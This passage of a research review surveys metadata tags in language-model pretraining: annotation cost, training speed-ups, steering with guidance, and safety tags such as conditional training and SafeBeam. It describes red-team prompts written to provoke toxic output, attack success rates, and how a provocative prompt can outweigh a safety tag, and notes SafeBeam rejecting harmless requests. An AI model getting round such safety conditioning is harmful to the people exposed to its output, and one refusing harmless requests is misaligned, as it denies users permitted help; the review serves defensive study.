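The paper describes the compute needed for labelling as fixed, because the same labels can serve models of any size. This is true for a given body of text, but larger models usually train on more text, which also needs labels. Springer and colleagues used 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens for their three model sizes. Labelling still takes a smaller share of the total compute as models grow, because the compute needed to label a token stays the same while the compute needed to train on it rises roughly in proportion to the model's size. If labelling takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at 2.5 billion parameters, it should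 take about 15% as much as training at 25 billion.

Repeating the data is another way to reduce the compute spent on labelling. Castillo and colleagues labelled 54 billion tokens and made nearly ten passes over them, so labelling took between 5% and 10% of their compute budget. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass of the same length would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining. They attribute their model's slightly lower benchmark scores to the repetition.

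Much of the compute in Springer and colleagues' pipeline goes to running a large general-purpose model on every paragraph. The prompt contains dozens of words of instructions, so for a short paragraph the annotator may process more instructions than text. Springer and colleagues expect a simpler scheme to use less compute but did not try one.

Madsen and colleagues built an annotator that needs less compute. They first used a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters to tag the 44 million sample chunks. This produced about 500 million tags, including 14 million distinct ones, of which only about 1 million occurred more than 15 times. They grouped tags of similar meaning into a fixed list of concepts, then trained a classifier based on a 0.6-billion-parameter network to assign these concepts to chunks. The classifier labelled 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as the large model.

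Madsen and colleagues had another language model score each label's relevance to its chunk at each stage, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means at least minimally present. The large model's free-form tags averaged 3.62. Replacing those tags with the matching concepts from the researchers' fixed list lowered the average to 3.50, and the concepts that the small classifier chose for new text averaged 2.94. The drop is large enough to matter to anyone who wants precise control, and most of it came from the small classifier. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the automatic judge, but they rated only small samples.

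Cheap general-purpose annotators also have a more basic problem: they break the required format. Madsen and colleagues tried several before choosing theirs. Phi models repeated themselves endlessly, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often returned the wrong number of fields. Format errors in 1% of the answers would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. Springer and colleagues' flat list of pairs has less structure to get wrong than the four to six fields that Madsen and colleagues required, but it treats every kind of text alike. Madsen and colleagues wrote separate fields for each domain, such as problem type and proof method for mathematics, and language and design for code. Keys such as location and sentiment are of little use for a proof, and Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for mathematics could name a proof strategy.

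### Benchmark accuracy at an equal token budget

Springer and colleagues trained the tagged and untagged models on the same total number of tokens. Tags counted toward that total, so the tagged models were trained on less text, but the researchers don't report how much less. After pretraining, they gave both kinds of model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the same 939,000 conversations, adding tags to the replies for the tagged models. The scores below come from the fine-tuned models. The average covers nine multiple-choice and yes/no tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning, and the mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

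| Parameters | Training tokens | Nine-test average, tagged | Nine-test average, standard | GSM8K, tagged | GSM8K, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 54.5% | 53.1% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 56.6% | 57.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| 2.5 billion | 50 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% | 36.4% | 35.4% |

Springer and colleagues conclude that tagging preserves performance. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the near-tie at the largest size depends heavily on one test. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the tagged 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% and the standard one 57.2%. The tagged model scored 0.6 to 3 points lower on seven of the other eight tests. BoolQ looks erratic here, since the standard models' scores went from 55.4% to 61.7% and back to 57.2% as the models grew. Without BoolQ, the tagged model's average trails by 1.2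 points at the largest size and 1.4 at the middle size, and leads by 0.9 at the smallest.

The small loss may be real, since a model that has read less text would be expected to score slightly lower. It could equally be chance, because the paper gives one score for each model and no spread across repeated runs. The table also can't isolate the effect of the tags on pretraining, because it compares two complete pipelines, and fine-tuning may have hidden or created a difference between the pretrained models. At most, it shows that a developer can replace some text with tags at this scale without losing more than a point or two.

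### Whether the annotator's mistakes matter

Springer and colleagues say their method "does not require perfect annotations". They reason that occasional mistakes don't harm training because the method preserves the variety of the tags even when some are wrong. They don't test this experimentally. A direct test would be to give a known share of the chunks the wrong tags, retrain, and see what changes.

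The argument is sound for the left-hand factors, which govern the choice of tags. If a few paragraphs have tags that belong elsewhere, the tags are still as varied as before, and the aim was more varied answers. The argument is weaker for the right-hand factors, which govern whether the text fits its tag, because each wrong tag is an example of text that doesn't match its tag.

Random slips and consistent errors also have different effects. If the annotator often labels wistful or ironic endings as sad, as in the bread story, the model learns that "sad" includes them, and a user who sets sentiment:sad will get text that the annotator would label sad. The annotator also lists only the most relevant attributes, so plenty of text set in Paris has no location tag, and leaving out the tag does not keep Paris out of the output. Castillo and colleagues address this by letting a feature be marked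 explicitly as absent.

The closest evidence on how often tags are plainly wrong comes from Madsen and colleagues. Their automatic judge rated 97.5% of the large model's tags as at least minimally present in the chunk, which leaves about 1 in 40 with no visible basis. That figure is for a different annotator and doesn't count tags the annotator missed.

Even rare mistakes can make a tag much less effective when the context makes the tagged content unlikely. Suppose the annotator writes location:Paris for 80% of the chunks set in Paris and, by mistake, for 0.1% of all other chunks. The tag is then 800 times as likely on a Paris chunk as on any other. Since the annotator sees only the chunk, Bayes' rule implies that the tag multiplies the odds of a Paris setting by 800, whatever the earlier text. If the context already makes Paris a 1 in 10 chance, a perfectly trained model given the tag will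 write about Paris 99% of the time. If the context makes it a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the story so far takes place on a ship in the Pacific, the model will write about Paris only 44% of the time. This matches the training data, where the tag would be a mistake in the other 56% of such cases.

A model that chooses its own tags rarely has this problem, because it mostly picks tags that the context makes likely. Springer and colleagues' models choose tags this way, so their claim may well hold for those models. The annotator's accuracy matters much more when a user sets a tag to change the direction of the text.

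## Which tags speed up training and which ones steer

Gao and colleagues used tags mainly to help a model learn more from the same amount of pretraining text. Researchers test for this speed-up by training one model with tags and another without, then comparing their benchmark scores with no tag in the prompt. They test for steering by changing the tag and seeing how the output changes. The same tag can do well on one test and badly on the other.

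### Web domains and the cooldown

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It uses masked domain tags for the first 90% of training and plain text for the cooldown, with the learning rate continuing on its original schedule. Web crawls already record the addresses, so the method needs no annotator and almost no extra computation.

The main experiment used a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. It averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, with five solved examples and no tag in each prompt, compared with 55.7% for standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the paper reports the same performance with 33% less data.

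That figure depends heavily on two of the ten tests. The MeCo model beat the standard model by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. On the other eight tests, the averages were 59.5% for standard training, 59.7% for MeCo and 60.0% for standard training on 240 billion tokens. The standard model's OpenBookQA score was 50.2% after 48 billion tokens but 46.0% at the end of training, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

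The evidence that tags help is stronger than the evidence for how much they save. The gain from tags was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion, though the largest model trained on only 80 billion tokens. On two other web collections, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. If tags made no difference, all six comparisons would favour them only one time in 64. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run on different data and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the average. Those runs shared their first nine tenths, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

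Tags improved the model's benchmark scores but did not make it better at predicting untagged text. Its perplexity on unseen documents (2 to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for standard training and 12.9 for the longer standard run.

Without a cooldown, the average fell from 56.7% to 50.3%. Much of the drop came from a test of everyday reasoning, where the score fell from 64.8% to 37.2%, while several other tests changed by less than three points. Mixing the cooldown's 10% of plain text evenly through training instead gave an average of 56.4%. Doubling the cooldown made almost no difference, and tripling it lowered the average to 56.2%.

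### What an address contributes

Gao and colleagues then varied the tag while keeping the model, the amount of text and the cooldown the same.

| Tag | Ten-test average |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Domain for the most frequent 2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3% |
| Domain for the most frequent 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4% |
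| Topic written by a language model | 56.6% |
| Domain | 56.7% |
| Domain replaced by a random string | 56.7% |
| Full address | 56.8% |

In the random-string row, each site's pages shared one meaningless code, and the model did as well as it did with readable addresses. A tag therefore seems able to speed up training just by showing which documents belong together. Scores were lower with only the most frequent sites, which suggests that rare sites help too, although the differences are small.

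Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why grouping helps, but they didn't test either one. The model may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, or it may form a better-organised representation of the corpus without judging quality.

Random strings would be of little use for steering. A user could perhaps request a known site by its code, but an invented code would have no learned meaning. Invented web addresses worked with CTRL because the parts of an address had meanings that carried over to new combinations.

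Topics such as "technology leader biography" worked nearly as well as domains, so the tags don't have to group text by source. But producing the topic tags took about 1,500 processor-hours, roughly as much as pretraining the model.

### Coarse and fine tags

Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, compared kinds of tag in two further studies. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They put each tag between two special markers, and left the space between the markers empty for 10% of the data throughout training instead of using a cooldown. They also left it empty when testing for a speed-up.

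The first study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested three kinds of tag: full web addresses, quality scores rounded to a whole number, and a topic and format chosen from fixed lists. When tested with five examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses matched the standard model's final score of 46.7% after 60 billion tokens and finished at 47.8%. The model trained with quality scores finished at 46.6%, and the one trained with topics and formats at 46.7%. Adding the quality score to the address removed the gain and lowered the final score to 46.1%.

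The EPFL team also trained a model with MeCo's cooldown, and it scored 46.7%, no better than standard training. They suggest that differences in data, model or evaluation software may explain why they couldn't reproduce MeCo's result. Gao and colleagues also trained most of their models at ten times the EPFL team's peak learning rate. No one has isolated the cause. Both teams found some benefit from addresses, but only one team's results support MeCo's exact recipe.

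In the second study, Fan and colleagues used finer versions of the two tags that had failed. They recorded the quality score to one decimal place and had a language model write the topic and format as free text, such as "quantum physics, research paper". They also tried putting each tag after the text. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks with no tag given. The standard model scored 46.7%.

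| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, to one decimal place | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, written freely | 47.3% | 47.3% |

With the finer quality score placed before the text, the model matched the standard model's final result after 60 billion tokens, the same number as with the address. With the finer topics there instead, it needed 80 billion. So the division in the first study's title depends partly on how detailed the tags are. Topics can also speed up training if they are specific enough, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for model-written topics. The gains are still only about half a point. Fan and colleagues averaged results over three random seeds for the settings that beat standard training, but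 not for the others, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

Combining two useful tags did not combine their benefits. A model given both the address and the finer quality score learned faster than standard training at first, but ended up about the same. Putting the address before the text and a coarse quality score after it was no better than using the address alone. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* suggests that the groups a model infers from addresses may conflict with the categories the researchers assign. Such a conflict would explain why adding a second tag can do harm, but neither study tests this explanation.

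Fan and colleagues also split the address into parts. The domain alone gave 47.2%, the path after it 46.9%, and the opening "https://" 46.6%. The path lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full address, probably through copying, but produced only a fifth of the benchmark gain. Attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each earlier token, were also misleading, because much of the attention went to "https://", which made no difference.

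### Tags after the text and tags without content

A tag placed after the text can't steer that text, so Fan and colleagues used such tags only as an extra prediction task. To predict a page's topic, the model needs a usable summary of the page, and learning to form one may help with other tasks. Training with the best tags in this position matched standard training with 20% less text.

The finer quality score helped when it came before the text but hardly at all when it came after. Fan and colleagues suspect that training focused the model too much on predicting the exact score. To check, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the networks' activations. Probes on the model that predicted exact scores did slightly better at identifying quality and worse at identifying topic, as their explanation implies.

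Tags with no content produced a stranger result. Fan and colleagues added five new symbols to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of the training sequences. Because the symbols never change, they carry no information about a document. The model still scored 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for a pair of empty markers alone.

The symbols come before the text, so their activations can't store anything about it, but later tokens can draw on them to varying degrees. In artificial documents of three quality levels, tokens in the high-quality documents attended much less to the fourth symbol than those in the others. Fan and colleagues found no comparable pattern for topic or format. They conclude that the model had learned to use the symbols to register quality. The attention pattern is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show that using the symbols this way caused the higher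 benchmark score.

### Short prompts

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained on text tagged with URLs led by 1.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples, but by only 0.2 when it included none. Gao and colleagues used five examples in their main comparisons, so their results don't show whether MeCo's advantage would hold with fewer examples.

The EPFL team thought this agreed with Higuchi and colleagues, who found that models trained on tagged artificial sentences failed when a prompt was short and had no tag. Each sentence started as a single symbol and grew over five rounds. In each round, every symbol was replaced with two or three others, under rules set by one of the grammar's five two-way choices. Higuchi and colleagues varied whether the tag revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices.

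| Choices in the tag | Correct from 5 tokens | Correct from 10 tokens | Correct from 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Tags with a little information did almost no harm with short prompts and gave a modest gain with longer ones. The full tag did severe harm and gave no clear gain. Higuchi and colleagues argue that a longer prompt makes up for the model's weakness at inferring the grammar, so the benefit of training with tags can appear. They advise against tags that specify more than a typical prompt would reveal.

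That advice is hard to reconcile with the EPFL results, in which the more detailed tags were the useful ones. But the settings are very different. A benchmark question without examples still contains far more evidence about its topic than five tokens of an artificial grammar, and adding examples also shows the model what form the answer should take. On short prompts, the EPFL model lost most of its lead but didn't collapse, so it showed at best a mild version of the same effect.

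Probing results from the two settings appear to conflict. Fan and colleagues probed their models after up to 100 tokens of untagged text for the document's quality, its topic and, in articles from the *Guardian*, which of 13 writers was the author. The standard model did worst on all three. Higuchi and colleagues found that their tagged models did worse on short prompts, though the gap had largely closed by 50 or 100 tokens. These findings would be compatible if a tagged model needs more text to identify what kind of document it is processing but eventually does so more accurately. Probing Fan and colleagues' models after five or ten tokens would be a simple way to check.

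### Tags in a large model

The Chinese company StepFun used these methods at a much larger scale for *Step 3.5 Flash*, a model with 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for each token. StepFun pretrained the model on about 17.6 trillion tokens and put a readable string before each training example, giving its type of content (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. The company cites earlier work on data efficiency as its reason for adding the string.

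StepFun began masking the string after about 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of pretraining. Masking can save only a little. If the string takes up 20 of a document's 1,000 tokens, masking removes 2% of the positions from the loss.

StepFun marks the start of masking on its plot of the training loss, and it reports strong benchmark scores for the finished model. But it doesn't compare the model with one trained without the string, or training with masking to training without it. Its controlled comparisons of model design are about attention and gating. Its account of the string doesn't include a test of steering either. The benchmark scores therefore show that a model trained with tags can be strong, but not that the tags helped.

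### How much the tags steered

Gao and colleagues tested steering after their model's cooldown, the last 16 billion tokens of training, which had no tags. They gave the model benchmark questions without solved examples, each preceded by the real web address of either 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
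| Easier school science | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Harder school science | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Everyday reasoning | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Elementary science | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

The same address scored higher on all four tests, by 4.0 to 7.3 points. Forum posts and trivia pages differ in how often they state facts correctly, so this looks like real steering. But the table has no results for a standard model given these addresses, and such a model may also associate Fact Monster with correct answers.

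Invented addresses had less effect when the prompt contained five examples. On everyday reasoning, www.quizsmart.com raised the tagged model's score by 1.4 points and the standard model's by 1.3. On the easier science test, www.sciencestudyquiz.com lowered both models' scores.

To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model with no prompt and scored them with an automatic classifier. Starting from the address en.wikipedia.org reduced toxicity several-fold compared with a standard model given no address. CTRL's Wikipedia code had also worked well when there was no opening text to conflict with it.

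*URLs Help, Topics Guide* used a stronger form of steering called classifier-free guidance. The program runs the model twice for each token, once with the tag and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

p(next token) ∝ p(next token | context) × [p(next token | context, tag) / p(next token | context)]^γ

With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula gives ordinary conditioning. The study mostly used γ = 1.5. If the tag doubles a word's probability, this setting multiplies it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

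The researchers gave each model 50 openings about health and 50 about history, and had it continue each one for 64 tokens. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The table gives the average rating without a tag, then with guidance.

| Prompts and tag | Model trained with that tag | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Health, web address | 8.19 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 8.12 |
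| Health, topic and format | 8.01 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.66 |
| Health, quality score | 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.09 |
| History, web address | 5.70 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 6.04 |
| History, quality score | 5.36 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 7.04 |

The topic and format tag produced the largest gains in the tagged models, 1.06 points on health and 1.80 on history. It was also the only tag that improved the model trained with it more than it improved the standard model on both subjects. With ordinary conditioning, the same tag changed the ratings by only +0.25 on health and −0.12 on history, so the clear effect required guidance.

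The ratings are noisy. The standard model without a tag is the same model in every row, yet its average ranges from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history, so a gain of half a point could be chance. The test also measured the quality of the text more than how well the model followed the tag. Every tag suited its prompts, and an accurate, coherent continuation could score well whether or not the tag had shaped it.

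The samples illustrate control better. Given the tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model continued the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1 it gave a sensible reason, then turned to Roman clothing. At γ = 2 it gave Caesar's taste in makeup as the reason, and at γ = 4 his jewellery. Stronger guidance made the text fit the tag more closely but also made it less accurate. These are single examples, so they don't show how often steering succeeds.

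Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to measuring one. They trained models on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. Their test included 1,700 questions that don't name a country but whose answers depend on it, such as which agency publishes census figures. They paired each question with two countries, and a model succeeded if, for each country, it ranked that country's answer above the other's.

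Both kinds of model received the country and continent at test time. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained on tags succeeded on 7.8% of the pairs and the ordinary model on 6.0%. With 3 billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. At the larger size, training on the tags therefore added less than 3 points, and most of the success came from putting the place in the prompt, which works without tagged pretraining.

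### Why a tag might steer without speeding up training

The fixed topic and format tags did not speed up training but had the largest effect under guidance. This is possibly because the text soon makes its topic clear, so the model learns little from a topic tag, but the tag can still influence what the model writes about before the text has established a topic. None of these studies tested this explanation.

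Choosing one of 24 equally likely topics takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. In a document of 1,000 tokens, a topic tag can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.0046 bits per token on average. That is little more than 0.1% of the loss of Gao and colleagues' standard model, whose perplexity of 13.2 corresponds to about 3.7 bits per token. But when the model writes from an empty prompt, the same 4.6 bits raise the chance of the requested topic from 1 in 24 to a near certainty. The opening sentences then help to keep the rest of the text on that topic.

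Some of the evidence fits. Fan and colleagues saw no visible drop in training loss from topic tags. Mukherjee and colleagues found that tags matter more when the prompt leaves a choice open. They compared a model trained and tested with tags to one trained and tested without them. On questions that didn't name the country, the model with tags was more accurate by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and by 9.2 points at 3 billion. The gain was smaller on questions that named the country.

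The explanation accounts less well for training speed. If a tag helped training by supplying information about the coming text, more informative tags should help more. The quality score, given to one decimal place, ranges from 2.5 to 5.0, so it carries at most 4.7 bits. The fixed topics and formats can carry up to 9.2 bits, yet the quality score sped up training and they didn't. The five constant symbols, which carry no information, also helped. The quality score didn't visibly lower the training loss, which counts against the idea that its tag stays informative for longer because quality is harder to infer from the opening of a page.

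The argument from information can explain why a topic tag steers generation while barely changing the loss, but not why some other tags raise benchmark scores. One could test the explanation of steering directly by measuring how much the tag lowers the loss at each position in a document, then changing the tag at the same positions during generation. If the explanation is right, the drop in loss and the effect of changing the tag should both be largest in the first few sentences and shrink as the text makes its topic clear.

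## Tags that mark text as good, bad or unsafe

Topics and web addresses describe a text without judging it. Developers also use tags that grade text, because the web contains insults, private phone numbers, careless code and instructions for crimes, and an ordinary pretrained model learns to produce all of these. A developer could delete such text before training. The alternative is to keep it, tag it, and ask the model only for the other kind. The case for tagging depends on five claims:

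- A model gains something from training on bad text.
- The tag ties what the model learns from that text to a condition, so the bad behaviour appears only when the condition holds.
- Setting the good tag when the model writes keeps the bad behaviour out.
- The labels track the trait that the developer cares about.
- Users can't set the tag themselves.

If bad text teaches a model nothing useful, deleting it is simpler. The other four claims determine whether keeping it is safe.

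### Good and bad tokens

Korbak and colleagues started this line of work with an experiment in 2023. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Separate models were trained for three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal data, and following the official style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of code, and a program put a "good" token before it if the score passed a cutoff and a "bad" token otherwise. The team favoured strict cutoffs that gave the "good" token to only about the safest 5% of sentences.

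They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scored sentences instead of raising it.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better-scored sentences more weight in the loss.
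- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but bases the weight on how far the score exceeds the model's own forecast of it.

The team measured toxicity by having each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and using the classifier to estimate the probability that each text was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. The conditional training average fell throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off. Each text from the conditionally trained model began with a single good token, and the program blocked the good and bad tokens after that. So one token at the start was enough to affect texts of up to 128 tokens, even though nearly every sentence in training had its own.

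Conditional training also produced the least personal data, about one detected item every 770 characters. Filtering did slightly better on code style.

A model can avoid bad text by becoming worse at writing in general, so the team also measured capability. Their main measure was the distance from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model:

distance = average over GPT-3's texts x of log [p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x)].

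The distance from GPT-3 is small when the model gives high probability to the texts that GPT-3 writes. On toxicity, conditional training beat every other method on both the distance and the toxicity score. On personal data and code style, no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering increased the distance more than any other method on those two goals. The distance somewhat favours ordinary pretraining, because GPT-3 was trained that way.

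The conditional models scored close to the ordinary ones on tests of language understanding and were slightly better at guessing the last word of a passage. But the ordinary model solved more problems than the conditional one on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Filtering and both weighted methods did as well as conditional training or better on HumanEval, but only filtering caught up with the ordinary model, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

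The comparison with filtering was slightly uneven. The team filtered whole documents and kept the best quarter, so the filtered model was trained on the same text four times, while the conditional model was trained on all the text once. They didn't try filtering individual sentences.

Conditional training slightly reduced the variety of words across texts, though the texts were no more repetitive. The strict cutoff may be one reason, since the safest 5% of sentences probably cover a narrower range of subjects than the rest, but the experiment didn't test this.

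### Prompts designed to provoke bad text

The team then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts to provoke the bad behaviour. In each round it received four earlier prompts, chosen to favour the most successful, and wrote 20 more. After ten rounds, the conditional models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data. Models trained with unlikelihood training resisted the prompts by far the best on toxicity but the worst on personal data. Scores for every method worsened through the tenth round without levelling off.

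As in the Paris example, labelling errors limit how far a tag can outweigh the context. If the classifier gives the good token to 5% of harmless sentences and 0.05% of toxic ones, the token divides the odds of a toxic sentence by 100. If the prompt alone would make a toxic sentence 1% likely, the token lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000, but if the prompt would make it 99% likely, even a perfectly trained model will still write something toxic about half the time. Stricter labelling would help, but a sufficiently provocative prompt can outweigh any fixed factor. Castillo and colleagues later tested their own tags against hostile prompts and edits to the model's activations.

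Another project, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), tested similar tags in two forms, a numerical score such as "toxicity: 0.1" and a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. The score reduced the probability of toxic output by 54%, and the sentence reduced it by 61%. Neither lowered results on five language benchmarks.

### A warning tag scattered through unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only unsafe text. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and inserted copies of one reserved token at random positions throughout each unsafe passage. The copies amounted to 5% of the passage's length. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% led to the fewest successful attacks.

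Since the loss includes the tag, the model also learns to predict it. The tag is the next token about 5% of the time in unsafe text and never in safe text. A well-trained model should therefore give the tag a probability of about 0.05 times its estimated probability that the passage is unsafe. This means a program can use the language model as a safety classifier at every token.

Maini and colleagues built their decoding method, SafeBeam, on this. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with the most likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before choosing which results to keep, SafeBeam discards the half that the tag is most likely to follow. It then keeps the most probable of the rest.

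Ranking the candidates avoids a problem with using a fixed threshold. Unsafe training text has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of running for 100 tokens without a tag, so as an answer grows without one, the model should become more confident that the text is safe, even if its content is getting worse. This doesn't affect the ranking, because all the candidates at a given step are equally long. But SafeBeam always keeps half of the candidates and discards the rest, even when all are harmless or all are harmful.

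The tag was one of several changes to training. Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text with explanations of the danger, and turned the worst text into refusals and moral lessons. They then trained each model to be a safe assistant, fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, and counted how often it complied with harmful requests. The mathematics step matters because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals.

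| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus the warning tag | About 8% |

The headline drop in attack success, from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from all the changes combined. The new data account for 18.8 of the 30.4 points, and the last step, which added the tag and SafeBeam, accounts for 11.6. That step does not isolate the effect of the tag, because the tagged model also received tagged examples during assistant training, and the ablation does not separate the effect of learning the tag from the effect of SafeBeam's use of it. Adding the tag only after pretraining left attack success at about 30%.

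A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), indicates that the tag does change the model. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of similar models, and the classifiers separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when the model had trained with the tag from the beginning. This shows that the model represents the distinction more clearly, which SafeBeam needs, but it doesn't show that the model behaves more safely under ordinary decoding.

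SafeBeam can also make a model less helpful, because it rejects some harmless requests. Sam and colleagues found that it rejected somewhat more of them when tagging had started earlier, although the answers that got through were more often helpful. Maini and colleagues' original work found no loss on general benchmarks, but the models in that comparison were trained with only the changes to the data, not the tag.

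### What a model gains from bad text

Maini and colleagues found that attacks were more successful against models trained only on the safest text than against models trained on raw web text. They think a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues likewise found that, before any assistant training, the models trained only on safe data were the least safe under ordinary sampling.

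Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the benefit of bad text more directly. They trained models with 1 billion parameters, without tags, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0 to 25% of the data. They then tried to remove the toxicity with activation steering at three strengths. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10%, on prompts about minority groups and on openings of ordinary web sentences. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on normal web text, which measures damage to general ability.

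| 4chan data | Steering | Toxicity, minority groups | Toxicity, web sentences | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

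The 4chan data made the output more toxic without steering, but less toxic at every strength of steering. Li and colleagues propose that a model with enough toxic examples develops a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so an edit can reduce toxicity with fewer side effects. When 4chan data exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

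The same strength of steering damaged the 4chan model more, though, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one give nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on prompts about minority groups (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on web sentences (14.3 against 13.3). Stronger support comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. After this training, toxicity on web sentences was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 4chan model, with almost equal loss.

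Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of worded toxicity tag, scores and sentences. On prompts about minority groups, score tags lowered the clean model's toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0, and sentence tags lowered it to 19.0. On web sentences, toxicity fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with score tags and 30.1 with sentence tags. The effect there might have been weak because the tags had few toxic examples to mark, if the tagged models trained only on filtered text. Li and colleagues see a drawback in the method, because inserting artificial strings distorts the language the model learns. Score tags raised the loss to 2.71, and sentence tags raised it to 2.73.

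The strongest counter-evidence concerns knowledge rather than toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining text token by token, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. This refusal training worked better after removing tokens, but worse after removing whole documents. The paper suggests that toxicity may differ because a model that has never trained on medical terms can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, whereas toxic writing mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text.

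Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to which questions in a field a model should refuse. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) studied this with dangerous and ordinary questions about viruses. They trained models to refuse the dangerous questions unless a special token was present, and to answer them if it was. They varied the share of those answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. The models that retained more dangerous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 over 24 runs. It is still better evidence than a comparison of existing models would be, because the researchers varied the training answers at random.

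The value of bad text therefore depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants to keep a model away from a whole field may only need to delete the text about that field. But a model needs examples of both harmful and harmless uses of the same words and facts to learn to tell them apart.

### Whether the behaviour stays behind the tag

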